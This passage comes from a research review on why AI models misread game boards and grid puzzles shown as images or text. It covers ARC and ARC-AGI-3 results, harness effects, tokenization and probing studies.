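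Opus 5's planner and actor reports on the same screenshot disagreed 50.3% of the time, roughly twice as often as two reports from the same role. When the observation was text instead, the planner and actor reports disagreed 11.7% of the time. The two roles have different instructions and histories, so a model's report on an image seems to depend partly on the text that accompanies it.

The format can also change which short-term goal the actor pursues. A language model judged whether the actor followed the planner's goal in each stretch of play. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the actor followed the goal in 80.1% of stretches with screenshots and 59.3% with text, even though it won more often with text. Text may have given the actor a clearer view of the board, which let it recognize and ignore bad instructions, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Opus 5 followed the goal slightly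 more often with text (98.3%) than with screenshots (95.8%).

The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning for these games, which may have made the screenshots harder to use.

### Copying the picture into text

Extended reasoning can greatly improve how well models solve tasks presented as images. Rodriguez Salgado (2026) tested 16 model configurations on MazeBench, which contains 110 maze images from 5×5 to 20×20 cells. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. Without an added reasoning budget, every configuration solved between 2% and 12%.

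The models typically copied the picture into a text grid and then searched for a path step by step, using between 1,710 and 22,818 tokens per solved maze. Wong and colleagues similarly had models draw a map from a prose description before acting. A high score on maze pictures may therefore depend on both transcribing the picture correctly and solving the resulting text maze, and a model that has to answer quickly can't do much of either.

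These results overturn the 2024 conclusion by Paglieri and colleagues that reliable decision-making from images was "currently far outside our reach". None of the models they tested solved any of the box-pushing puzzles in MiniHack, even with text. By September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 playing alone succeeded in 70.9% of its Sokoban attempts from screenshots, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues, although those puzzles had only one or two boxes.

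Progress was also fast on the image tasks in *VisGym*. The project page lists GPT-5 as the best model, with a 26.4% success rate on the easy versions, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Wang and colleagues added later, reached 46.6%. They didn't include Gemini 3 Pro in their comparison with ASCII, so it may not share GPT-5's large gain from text.

Text still has an advantage after these improvements. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did better with text than with images on Sokoban and MiniGrid, and in GlyphBench, GPT-5.6 earned more reward in Craftax from a character grid than from images. None of these newer studies repeated the chess or tic-tac-toe comparisons from Ruoss and colleagues, so they don't show whether those results still hold.

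### Which errors each format invites

An image makes the overall shape of a board easy to see but can leave a cell's exact position unclear, while text states each cell's value but spreads the cells of a shape across the prompt. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

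The researchers first asked a model to state the rule in words, then asked the same model to apply it. They could switch between images and text at either step. The text listed the grid's colors as numbers, row by row. These are the percentages of 400 puzzles solved:

| Model | Text only, no separate rule | Rule from text, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to images |
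|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Images helped all three models find the rule but hurt their ability to apply it. The harm is much better established than the benefit. o4-mini solved 12 more puzzles when it found the rule from images, but 82 fewer when it applied the rule to images. The gain could partly be chance, because o4-mini's text-only score on the same 400 puzzles varied between two of the study's comparisons, from 42.25% to 40.5%. Still, all three models gained between 3 and 3.5 percentage points from finding the rule in images.

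When GPT-4o read one puzzle as numbers, it wrongly decided that the rule was to select the most frequent number. It found the correct rule from the pictures, which was to keep the large connected blocks of color. Connected blocks are harder to notice in text because vertically adjacent cells are far apart in the token sequence.

Zhang and colleagues observed that models given images of large grids confused cells with their neighbors. For example, a model may identify a red square but place it one column too far to the right. The model first cuts the image into patches, which may contribute to these errors.

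Text usually works better than images in games, probably because most moves in a grid game depend on exact positions. In one Sokoban level from Li, Zhang and colleagues, the actor read a box as one column farther right than it was. It pushed right twice, which made the puzzle impossible to finish, when it should have pushed right once and then moved up. Images work better for recognizing matchstick numerals because that task depends more on shape.

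Models make different errors with text and images, so one format can help check answers produced in the other. Zhang and colleagues had models solve a puzzle in text, then turned the answer into a picture and asked the same model whether it fit the examples. If the model said no, it tried again, for up to three rounds. This raised GPT-4o's score from 8.25% to 12.0%, compared with 8.75% when it checked its answers in text. Using images both to find the rule and to check the answer raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 35.0% to 42.25% and o4-mini's from 42.25% to 46.75%.

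This method uses each format in a separate step, but presenting an image and text together can worsen performance, as it did for several models in BALROG. *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (2026) finds that adding images to the text of math puzzles frequently lowers scores. Training on such puzzles improved results with text, images and both together, so lack of practice seems to matter, as it did with Agentick's character grids.

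## Experiments that separate misreading the board from poor planning

On some visual puzzles, misreading the input accounts for most of language models' failures. The evidence from games is less clear, because agents often win despite misstating where things are, and they also lose after noticing the right facts about the board.

A difference between formats doesn't show misreading by itself, because a format can also change how a model plans. An adjacency list, for example, makes a breadth-first search easy to write out. A model that reads a character grid just as accurately may never start one. Let *r* be the share of boards that a model reads correctly, *a* its success rate on those boards, and *b* its success rate on the boards it misreads. Its overall success rate *W* is then

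*W = r × a + (1 − r) × b*

A better format can raise *r*, so that the model misreads fewer boards. It can also raise *a*, if the model plans better from the same correct beliefs, or *b*, if the remaining misreadings matter less.

Suppose the agent in the 5×5 room is heading for the goal square at (1,5) and steps up from (3,2). It may have overlooked the wall, or it may know where the wall is but have chosen the move that reduces its straight-line distance to the goal, without planning a way around. The log would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can have someone else read the board for the model, ask the model what it believes, or take over part of the planning. Researchers have tried all three, and some also probe the model's internal activations for a map of the board.

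### Describing the pictures before reasoning about them

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the solving of visual puzzles into two stages. First, a vision-language model describes each image without seeing the others. Then a model receives all the images with their descriptions and solves the puzzle. Its results are compared with those of a model that gets only the images. A description of one image can't reveal a rule that connects several, so the model in the second stage still has to find the rule.

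The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colors. Bongard-LOGO shows drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and the model must assign a new drawing to one of the two groups. In ACRE, each picture shows some objects and a board that may light up, and the model must work out whether a new set of objects would light it.

On Mini-ARC, descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13% (from 12 to 30 of 149 puzzles), which is unlikely to be chance. On Bongard-LOGO, the same model went from 62% to 73%, but with 100 problems, that gain could more easily be luck. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. Each ACRE question has three possible answers, so if every question is scored separately, 34.5% is about what guessing would achieve.

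When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 solved the puzzles from them, the score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning in ACRE once another model had described the puzzles.

Wang and colleagues also went through samples of the models' written reasoning by hand. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong and concluded that about 80% of failures began in perception. The table shows their counts, with a last column calculated from them:

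| Puzzles and input | Sample | Misread | Read correctly, solved wrongly | Solved | Solved, as a share of those read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images | 50 | 39 | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 50 | 24 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Bongard-LOGO, images | 100 | 32 | 6 | 62 | 91% |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 100 | 13 | 14 | 73 | 84% |
| ACRE, images | 50 | 32 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
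| ACRE, with LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | 50 | 25 | 7 | 18 | 72% |
| ACRE, with GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 82% |

The last column estimates *a*, assuming that the models correctly read every puzzle they solved. On Mini-ARC, descriptions greatly increased the number of puzzles GPT-4o read correctly, while *a* stayed at about one half, as expected if the descriptions mainly improved reading.

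But reasoning still matters. GPT-4o failed half of the Mini-ARC puzzles it read correctly, so perfect reading would probably have brought its score to around 50%. Assigning each failure to the earliest error hides this, because a misread puzzle counts as a misreading even if the model would have failed it anyway. Across the three sets, misreadings fell from 103 with images alone to 62 with each model's own descriptions, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. By these counts, misreading caused 86% of failures with images alone and 65% with the model's own descriptions, so the 80% figure depends on the condition.

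Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement "solely" to better perception, because they assume that describing a single image shouldn't make the rule easier to find and that the extra text might even make reasoning slightly harder. This assumption is too strong. They prompt the describing model to pick out objects, colors and shapes as a person would, and deciding what counts as an object is often part of solving the puzzle. A rule about blue blocks is easier to find in a text that mentions a blue block than in one that lists the color of every cell. In Bongard-LOGO, naming a shape can come close to naming the concept. Likewise, describing the 5×5 room with "a wall separates the agent from the goal" gives the agent a little of the route planning along with the layout.

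The descriptions could also help by putting the puzzle into words, since models apply rules much more reliably to text than to images, as Zhang and colleagues found with ARC. They could also help by giving the model extra text to work with, which raises the same doubt as the maps that models draw for themselves.

The table gives some evidence against a large effect of this kind, because *a* hardly rose when a model used its own descriptions. But the two conditions estimate *a* from different puzzles. If the newly readable puzzles were harder, they would lower *a* and hide some of the effect.

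A stricter test could use programs to write the descriptions. A Mini-ARC puzzle is a grid of colors, so one program could list the color of every cell and another could list the connected blocks. With either description, the model would not need to read the image, but only the second would also group the cells into objects. The difference between the model's scores with the two descriptions would show how much that grouping helps.

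### Asking a game agent where it is

An experimenter can check how well a model reads a game board by asking it questions about the board. Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, did this with three small navigation games. The player must reach an exit in the first, fetch a key before leaving in the second, and deal with colored keys and doors in the third. The boards range from 6×6 to 10×10 cells, and the model sees each one as a grid of words such as "wall" and "floor".

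The experiment used 150 boards, made by moving the player's character to a random empty cell ten times for each of 15 levels. On each board, the model had to give the character's coordinates along with its next move. The experiment tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, with and without extended reasoning.

The models were bad at identifying the exact position. The smallest failed entirely, and larger models gave exact answers more often. Reasoning brought answers closer to the true position at every size, but it didn't consistently produce more exact answers. It increased them most clearly in the 8B model.

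Yet the larger models could play. With reasoning on, the 8B model won 70% of its games and the 1.7B model won 47%, compared with 14% and 7% without reasoning. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that the agents navigate by what is near them and don't need their exact position on the board. This makes sense for a single step, since the agent in the 5×5 room has to know that there is a wall to its right but not that it is standing in row 3.

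Asking for coordinates also tests more than whether the model can read the board. The model has to count the rows and columns, put the two numbers in the right order, and start counting from the same number as the experimenter, 0 or 1. An agent at (3,2) that answers (2,1) may have read the board correctly but counted from zero. In the second game, the grid shows the character as "nokey" until it picks up the key, so a model could fail because it doesn't recognize that word as its own character. Questions about the four neighboring cells, like those that Li, Zhang and colleagues asked in Sokoban, avoid the counting and are closer to what the model needs to know to choose a move.

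The most useful comparison would be between the model's moves on boards where it gets its position right and its moves on boards where it doesn't. The data exist, since each answer in this test came with a move. The overall averages show only that the same model can locate itself poorly and play successfully. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol often won when playing from screenshots despite errors in its reports.

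### Spatial errors in GVGAI-LLM

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) records what models get wrong in a much larger set of games. The benchmark shows 118 arcade-style games as character grids. The prompt explains the rules and symbols and gives the player's position, but includes nothing about earlier turns. GPT-4o-mini never won on 477 of the 540 levels.

Some of the errors are clear misreadings. Models confused rows with columns, read the board upside down, and treated distant objects as neighbors because the objects appeared on the same line of text. Some lost track of their own character when its symbol changed. For example, the character's name changes from "nokey" to "withkey" when it picks up a key, and Gemini sometimes responded as if the character had disappeared, although the prompt explained the change.

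Other errors are harder to classify. An agent that keeps walking into a wall between it and a key may not have noticed the wall, or may have noticed it but failed to plan a route around it. Li and colleagues describe such errors without counting them, so their account doesn't show how many losses began with a misreading.

Another experiment tested whether adding each object's row and column to the prompt would improve play. GPT-4o-mini played 25 episodes of each of six games with and without these labels. With them, its wins rose from zero to two in Aliens and from zero to one in Escape, and stayed at zero in the other four games. Neither increase was statistically significant.

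We can learn little from this about whether the labels helped the model read the board. If a model almost always loses even when it reads the board correctly, *a* is close to zero, and raising *r* hardly changes the win rate. The reasoning model o3-mini would have been a better model to test, since it won 52% of its Sokoban games and 72% of its Zelda games.

Search programs are a useful baseline because they get the exact state from the game and can try out moves in a simulator. In Real Sokoban, another of the six games, none of the three search programs that Li and colleagues tested ever won. They failed without misreading the board, so a language model's failure at the same game isn't good evidence that the model misread it.

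### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The disagreement about whether models misread the board or plan poorly has been sharpest over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and how to win. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colors, which the model receives as text in the official tests.

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, technical report, 2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. At least two people had solved every game the first time they played it, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released in spring 2026, scored 0.50%.

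Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, blames perception for most failures on these games. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of the game ls20 in several formats:

| What the model received | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 integers | 200–300, without finishing |
| An image of the same board | 12–24 |
| The image and a breakdown of its parts | 12 |
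| The same, with the option of running Python code | 6 |

People needed about 10 actions. Random play wins this level about once in 355 attempts, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, so the quick solutions probably weren't luck. But Banwait ran only one trial per format, and it is unclear why a single trial produced a range of action counts. Banwait also didn't ask the model what it saw. When given integers, the model kept running into boundaries. It may have misread where they were, or it may not have worked out which colors block movement.

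On a harder level of the same game, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 actions when it also had a briefing on what each object was for and how the game worked. This shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules. Its failure with only screenshots may not have come from misreading them, because the briefing also removed the need to discover the rules, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

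The same problem affects a comparison of nine ways to present the opening frames of two games. Banwait graded each presentation against a 28-point list of things a player needs to know, such as which object is the player and how to win. A text dump of the grid and its objects scored 3, and a cleaner drawing of the board scored 8. Spatial relations computed by a program, such as the number of steps to each object, scored 15. Guesses about each object's role scored 20, and a briefing that combined the drawing, relations and guesses scored 25.

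Making the board easier to see helped much less than suggesting what the objects were for. Those suggestions were often wrong on other games, where the program identified the player's character in only 6 of 14 cases. Banwait's agent therefore labels the suggestions as guesses and proposes an action to check each one, such as pressing an arrow key to see whether the supposed character moves.

When the complete agent played the 25 public games, the briefing made a modest difference:

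| | Briefing off | Briefing on |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass efficiency (average score from one run) | 59.4% | 63.5% |
| Levels cleared, out of 183 | 143 | 138 |
| Median actions on cleared levels, relative to people | 0.77 | 0.68 |

There was only one run of each kind, and the run with the briefing also had extra safeguards, a procedure for reviewing levels where the agent was stuck, and different memory settings, so Banwait calls the comparison suggestive. The agent without the briefing already received both an image and a grid of letters, so the comparison measures what a briefing adds to those formats and can't confirm the large gap between integers and images in ls20.

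The version that added the full briefing scored 16.53 on the benchmark's hidden games, up from 10.98. It also changed the agent's memory, and an earlier memory improvement had raised the score from 6.06 to 10.98.

Banwait also attributes 72% of the points lost in the run without the briefing to "perceptual misinduction". This is the share of lost points from levels the agent never cleared or never reached. An agent can fail a level for many reasons, so the percentage doesn't establish the cause. The evidence about causes comes from the agent's written reasoning. The agent typically restated its goal eight times on levels where it got stuck and once on levels it cleared. In one game it declared the level unsolvable after 739 actions and then took 1,240 more.

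Banwait's term covers wrong beliefs about what an object is or does, so it is much broader than misreading. For example, a player may know the color of every cell and still mistake a switch for decoration.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes similar mistakes but doesn't blame perception for them. ARC Prize staff examined 160 replays from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the most common failure, a model correctly noticed a local effect but didn't work out how the game as a whole behaved. In the game cd82, for example, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern. In another game, it won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory on the second level and got stuck.

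These cases show that the models read at least some changes on the board correctly, but they don't rule out other misreadings. To find failures, ARC Prize had coding agents compare each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and people then checked the findings. This method is good at catching a wrong theory of the game, but it could easily miss a model misreading an object's position by one column. A model can also notice that an object rotated without knowing exactly where it is.

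In its technical report, ARC Prize Foundation makes the stronger claim that frame perception and the interface format "are not limiting factors" for frontier models. As evidence, it reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

This evidence doesn't support the claim. The Duke harness lets the model run Python code on past frames, and the code can find an object's exact row and column, so the model doesn't have to read them from 64 lines of text. The TR87 result shows that the frames contain enough information to win and that a good harness can overcome the format. It doesn't show how well the model reads the same frames without code.

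### Near-perfect scores from text grids

By November 2026, the best models had essentially solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models explain only part of the rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two official harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The results table doesn't list the harness used for each score, but its 99.95% entry for GPT-6 is far too high for the Standard harness.

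OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history. The model received each frame as text in both conditions.

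The score nearly tripled without any change to the text format, which is strong evidence that the format wasn't the only obstacle. But better memory may also have reduced misreading. OpenAI observed that the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. A model that has already worked out where the walls are can reuse that conclusion, so it has fewer chances to misread them.

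Custom harnesses produced larger gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.95% over 25 games. The model's official score was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Strands harness saves the current board as a text file and logs every board and move. The model can search these files, write and run scripts, and plan several moves at a time. It wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games and never used a screenshot.

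GPT-6 Astra worked in much the same way when ARC Prize let it run code. It wrote programs that extracted the objects from each board, modeled the game and searched for a solution. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program and later added programs for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

These runs show that near-perfect play is possible with a text grid, but they don't show which part of the harness made the difference. A short script can list every red cell without error, so the model doesn't have to read the grid itself. Another script can search thousands of possible moves, which replaces much of the model's planning, and the log stores what the model would otherwise have to remember. In the 5×5 room, a program that finds the wall symbols and runs a breadth-first search would return the correct seven-step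 route, even if the model that wrote it couldn't say where the wall was.

The scores for Opus 5 also come from different games. The 25 public games are easier than the private ones used for the official 30.16% score, so the harness may account for only part of the difference.

The result of the benchmark's first milestone prize is hard to interpret for the same reason. The winner was a small open model in a harness called The Duck. It could run code and choose between an image, a character grid and a tool for examining parts of the board (ARC Prize, 2026). Its developers, Tufa Labs, attribute its success to using images as well as text and to better underlying models. The second- and third-placed agents used only images and didn't write code, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the win came from the choice of formats and how much from the use of code.

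One way to separate these effects would be to let scripts work only on a board that the model has typed out itself. The scripts could still search for moves, but any cell the model misread would stay wrong in the program. A large drop in performance compared with the full harness would show that reading the board with code had mattered. In the opposite condition, scripts could extract the objects and their positions, but the model would have to plan without running a search.

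## Why language models misread grids

Language models seem to misread grids mainly because they lose track of which row and column a symbol is in. When researchers print row and column numbers along the edges of an image, models locate objects far more accurately. In text, the model receives the board as one long sequence, and experiments on simpler tasks suggest that this causes similar errors. Merging adjacent characters into one token makes some tasks harder and others easier. Models probably also lack practice with maps, but this is harder to test.

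### Rows and columns in a single sequence

Suppose a character grid uses one token for each cell and one for each line break. On a board *W* cells wide, the cell in row *r* and column *c* is then token number

*(r − 1)(W + 1) + c*

A cell's right neighbor is the next token, but the cell below it comes *W* + 1 tokens later. In the 5×5 room, the agent at (3,2) is token 14. The wall to its right is token 15, the cell above is token 8 and the cell below is token 20. The goal square at (1,5) is token 5 and the floor cell at (2,1) is token 7, so they are two tokens apart although they lie on opposite sides of the room.

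A 64×64 board, the size of an ARC-AGI-3 frame, has 4,096 cells. With one token for each cell and line break, it is 4,160 tokens long, and each cell is 65 tokens away from the one below it. The two ends of a row are 63 tokens apart, while the two ends of a column are 4,095 apart.

Language models pass information between tokens through attention, which lets each token draw on any earlier one, so a model can connect two cells even when they are far apart in the text. But to find the cell directly above, the model has to look back exactly *W* + 1 tokens, and *W* changes from board to board. If it is off by one token, it lands in a neighboring column. Most language models also process text from left to right, so when they reach the agent's symbol they haven't yet processed the cells below it.

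Adjacency lists put neighboring cells side by side, which may help explain their advantage in the mazes of Li and colleagues.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler task with a similar difficulty. The model had to repeat a string exactly, so for each symbol it had to look back by a distance that depended on the string's length. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on many strings, and more often on longer or more repetitive ones. The researchers think that models find their place partly by matching the last few symbols to a similar stretch of the input. This goes wrong when the same stretch occurs many times, as runs of floor cells do on most game boards.

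Models normally number tokens in a single sequence. Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a row number and a column number, using line breaks to separate the rows. They trained small models on strings of up to 100 symbols. With the new numbering, a one-layer model perfectly copied strings up to a thousand times that long, while models with ordinary numbering did far worse. Qwen3-8B, which has ordinary numbering, still made errors after training on the same kind of copying task.

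This is good evidence that the numbering of positions causes copying errors. Wen and colleagues prove that two layers with a standard form of numbering are enough to copy correctly, but training seems to lead models to a less reliable method. The experiments didn't include game boards, where a model has to find a cell's neighbors as well as reproduce a row.

In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hid words in text grids of letters and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each word's coordinates. The models did best with words running left to right, second best with words running right to left, and worst with words running upward. A word spelled backward is probably about as unfamiliar as one spelled upward, but its letters stay close together in the token sequence. The distance between letters in the sequence therefore seems to matter in addition to reading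 habits.

*When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (Lo, Li et al., 2026) compared text with images after training models on each task. In one task, Conway's Game of Life, each cell lives or dies according to its eight neighbors, and the model has to write out the whole next board. The text model got 86.5% of 4×4 boards completely right, but only 46.6% of 8×8 boards. A related vision-language model stayed above 99.7% at every size.

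The text model did worse on 8×8 boards partly because they have four times as many cells to get right as the small boards. If errors in different cells are independent, the model got about 0.9% of cells wrong on the small boards and 1.2% on the large ones. Size mattered more when the task was to swap the rows and columns of a table of numbers. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 0.05% per number for 12×12 tables and 1.2% for 20×20 tables.

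Lo and colleagues also drew the tables of numbers as images of running text, without aligned columns. The vision-language model then did worse than the text model, so its advantage depended on the layout, not just on receiving an image. They caution that the text and image conditions differ in several other ways, including the models' earlier training. The result is compatible with the better play from text in most games, because those models had no special training on the pictures. It suggests that text's advantage could shrink or reverse with such training.

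### Merged tokens

The formula above fails when a tokenizer merges several symbols into one token. If the 5×5 room is written without spaces, a tokenizer might split it like this:

```
Row   Characters   Possible tokens
1     K.#.G        K | .# | .G
2     ..#..        .. | # | ..
3     .A#..        .A | # | ..
4     .....        .....
5     .....        .....
```

The wall in the first row is the second half of a token, while the wall below it is a token of its own. To detect that they line up, the model must have learned how many characters each token contains and in what order. The number of tokens between vertically adjacent cells also varies. With line breaks counted, the cell below the agent is four tokens away, and the one below that is another two.

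Some experimenters therefore force one token per cell, which keeps the distance between rows constant and gives each cell its own internal activations for researchers to examine. How they do this depends on the tokenizer. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, a 2024 work on ARC puzzles, put a space before each digit for older OpenAI models, whose tokenizer had a single token for a space followed by a digit. LLaMA's tokenizer already kept digits separate, so its grids needed no spaces. No choice of spacing gave one token per cell for OpenAI's chat models, and the paper let their digits merge. An experimenter comparing several models may have to choose between giving them identical text and comparable tokens.

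Bai and colleagues tested the effect of spacing by asking models which quarter of a grid contained an X. Their standard grids had spaces between the dots, and OpenAI's tokenizer combined each dot with a space. Without the spaces, it merged up to 32 dots into one token, and accuracy improved. The researchers think this left fewer tokens to count and made the X stand out. In a word search task, however, removing the spaces hurt performance because the tokenizer joined letters into chunks that didn't match the hidden word.

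So merging can help a model find one object on an empty board but hurt when the task requires identifying each symbol. Giving each cell its own token may not prevent misalignment either. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that GPT-5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, does better at arithmetic when the number of digits is a multiple of three. But models with one token per digit tended to misalign columns more often overall. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the spacing test.

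*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) removed tokens from a model's vocabulary so that grid cells could not be merged into one token, then trained the model on ARC puzzles. The model's success doesn't show how much the single-cell tokens contributed, because the training may also have helped.

### Six text formats and the model's activations

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, compared formats and then looked for a representation of the board inside a model. The agent had to reach a goal on an empty 5×5 grid within 10 steps. Six formats gave the same spatial information:

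- two kinds of coordinates, one in JSON and one in chess notation
- two grids, one made of symbols and one of words
- two prose descriptions, one by row and one by column

Martorell tested six LLaMA 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 11, 70 and 90 billion parameters. Each model played 100 games in each format, for 3,600 games in all, and had to name its next move without writing out any reasoning first.

Formats with coordinates worked best overall. The two smallest models succeeded about 10% of the time, close to random play, in every format except JSON. The 8B model reached the goal in 66% of games with JSON, but only 30% with the symbol grid, its best format without coordinates, and below 20% with the word grid and the column description. The two largest models succeeded at least 74% of the time in every format, and the 90B model reached 98% with JSON.

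The empty board probably favored coordinates. To go from (3,2) to (1,5) without walls, a model only has to compare two pairs of numbers, and either of two moves is correct. This may be why the result differs from the one in Craftax, where models did better with a character grid. Models also tended to do better with JSON than with chess notation, although both give coordinates, and Martorell suggests that models may have seen more JSON in training.

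Martorell trained linear probes on the 8B model's activations to predict which cells held the agent and the goal. The probes worked best around layer 5 of 32 when the board was described in coordinates or prose, and around layer 10 when it was shown as a grid. The model may need more processing to work out positions from a grid. In every layer, the probes predicted positions on new boards better than probes trained on shuffled answers did.

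That is an easy standard to meet, because the shuffled probes were extremely inaccurate. Each probe also used 4,096 activations but had at most 500 examples per format, and all the probes fit their training examples perfectly, which is a sign of overfitting. A probe trained on one format usually failed on the others, though it did less badly on the other format of the same type. Much of what the probes detected may therefore have been the prompt's wording.

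Some individual units depended less on the format. Across all six formats, Martorell found 448 units whose activity correlated with the agent's horizontal position, 258 with its vertical position and 373 with whether it was at the edge of the board. Another 286 units correlated with whether the model's chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal. No unit marked the same cell in every format.

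Martorell then switched off the 286 units while the model played with JSON. The model succeeded in 55% of games, compared with 59% with them on, a difference that could easily be chance. Switching off the position units didn't reduce success either. The study therefore shows that format changes both a model's activations and its play, but not that a faulty internal map causes wrong moves. Testing that would require comparing the decoded map with the model's move on each board. Other researchers have since probed GPT-OSS-20B for such maps.

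### How models keep track of columns

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence of layout tracking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper studies how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters already in the current line. The model estimates this number by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. When the researchers changed the estimate inside the model, where it broke the line also changed.

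A model can therefore estimate a column even when tokens contain several characters, but the estimate is rough. Probes on an early layer were typically off by about five characters, on lines of up to 150 characters. That may be accurate enough for breaking lines of prose, but it would be useless for finding a wall on a small board. The estimate is probably more precise near the start of a line, and it improves in later layers.

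Gurnee and colleagues also found internal features for the row and column numbers of tables. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) finds that in the middle layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention narrows to the cells needed to answer a question. According to *From Table to Cell* (2026), models that read text in both directions attend to the relevant cells more accurately than models that read from left to right. The models also differ in training, so reading direction may not be the only reason.

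### Practice with maps

Books, emails and code often have lines of limited width, so a model's training data includes many examples of where to break a line. Maps made of symbols are presumably much rarer, which would help explain why a model can track columns well enough for prose and still misread a board. None of the studies here measured how many maps were in a model's training data, so the evidence comes mainly from further training models on grids.

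Such training helps, but how much it helps varies widely. It greatly raised Qwen3.5-4B's score in Agentick, but it also taught the model how to play, so better grid reading may explain only part of the gain. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on ARC puzzles, and their accuracy improved but stayed below 10%. The text models of Lo and colleagues still made more errors on larger tables, even after training on the task they were tested on. Lack of practice therefore plausibly explains part of the difficulty, but this kind of training doesn't remove it.

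A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model from scratch on the same text, with maps added for only one, and then ask both what particular cells contain. These questions would measure how well the models read a grid without also testing how well they play.

### Patches and position in images

Vision-language models cut images into patches, and direct tests suggest that this causes errors mainly on very dense boards. A patch boundary can run through a cell, which might lead a model to put an object in the wrong column.

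In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to transcribe images of colored grids as numbers. Each image was 512×512 pixels, divided into 1,024 patches of 16×16 pixels. At that size, each cell of the 5×5 room would cover about 41 patches, whereas each patch would contain four cells of a 64×64 board.

The models failed on much smaller boards than that. GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of 6×6 grids without error but none of the 9×9 grids. Qwen3-VL-8B got only 35% of the cells right on 12×12 grids with three colors, about the same as guessing. Yet a probe trained on the output of that model's vision encoder, the part that processes the patches, identified every cell correctly on 32×32 grids, so the encoder had preserved the information and the model failed to use it.

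On denser grids, the probe did better when cells fit inside patches than when patch boundaries cut through them. So patches blur positions, but this can't explain the failure on 12×12 grids. The language part of the model seems to matter more there. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has the same type of vision encoder as the 8B version but a larger language model, got 62% of cells right on those grids.

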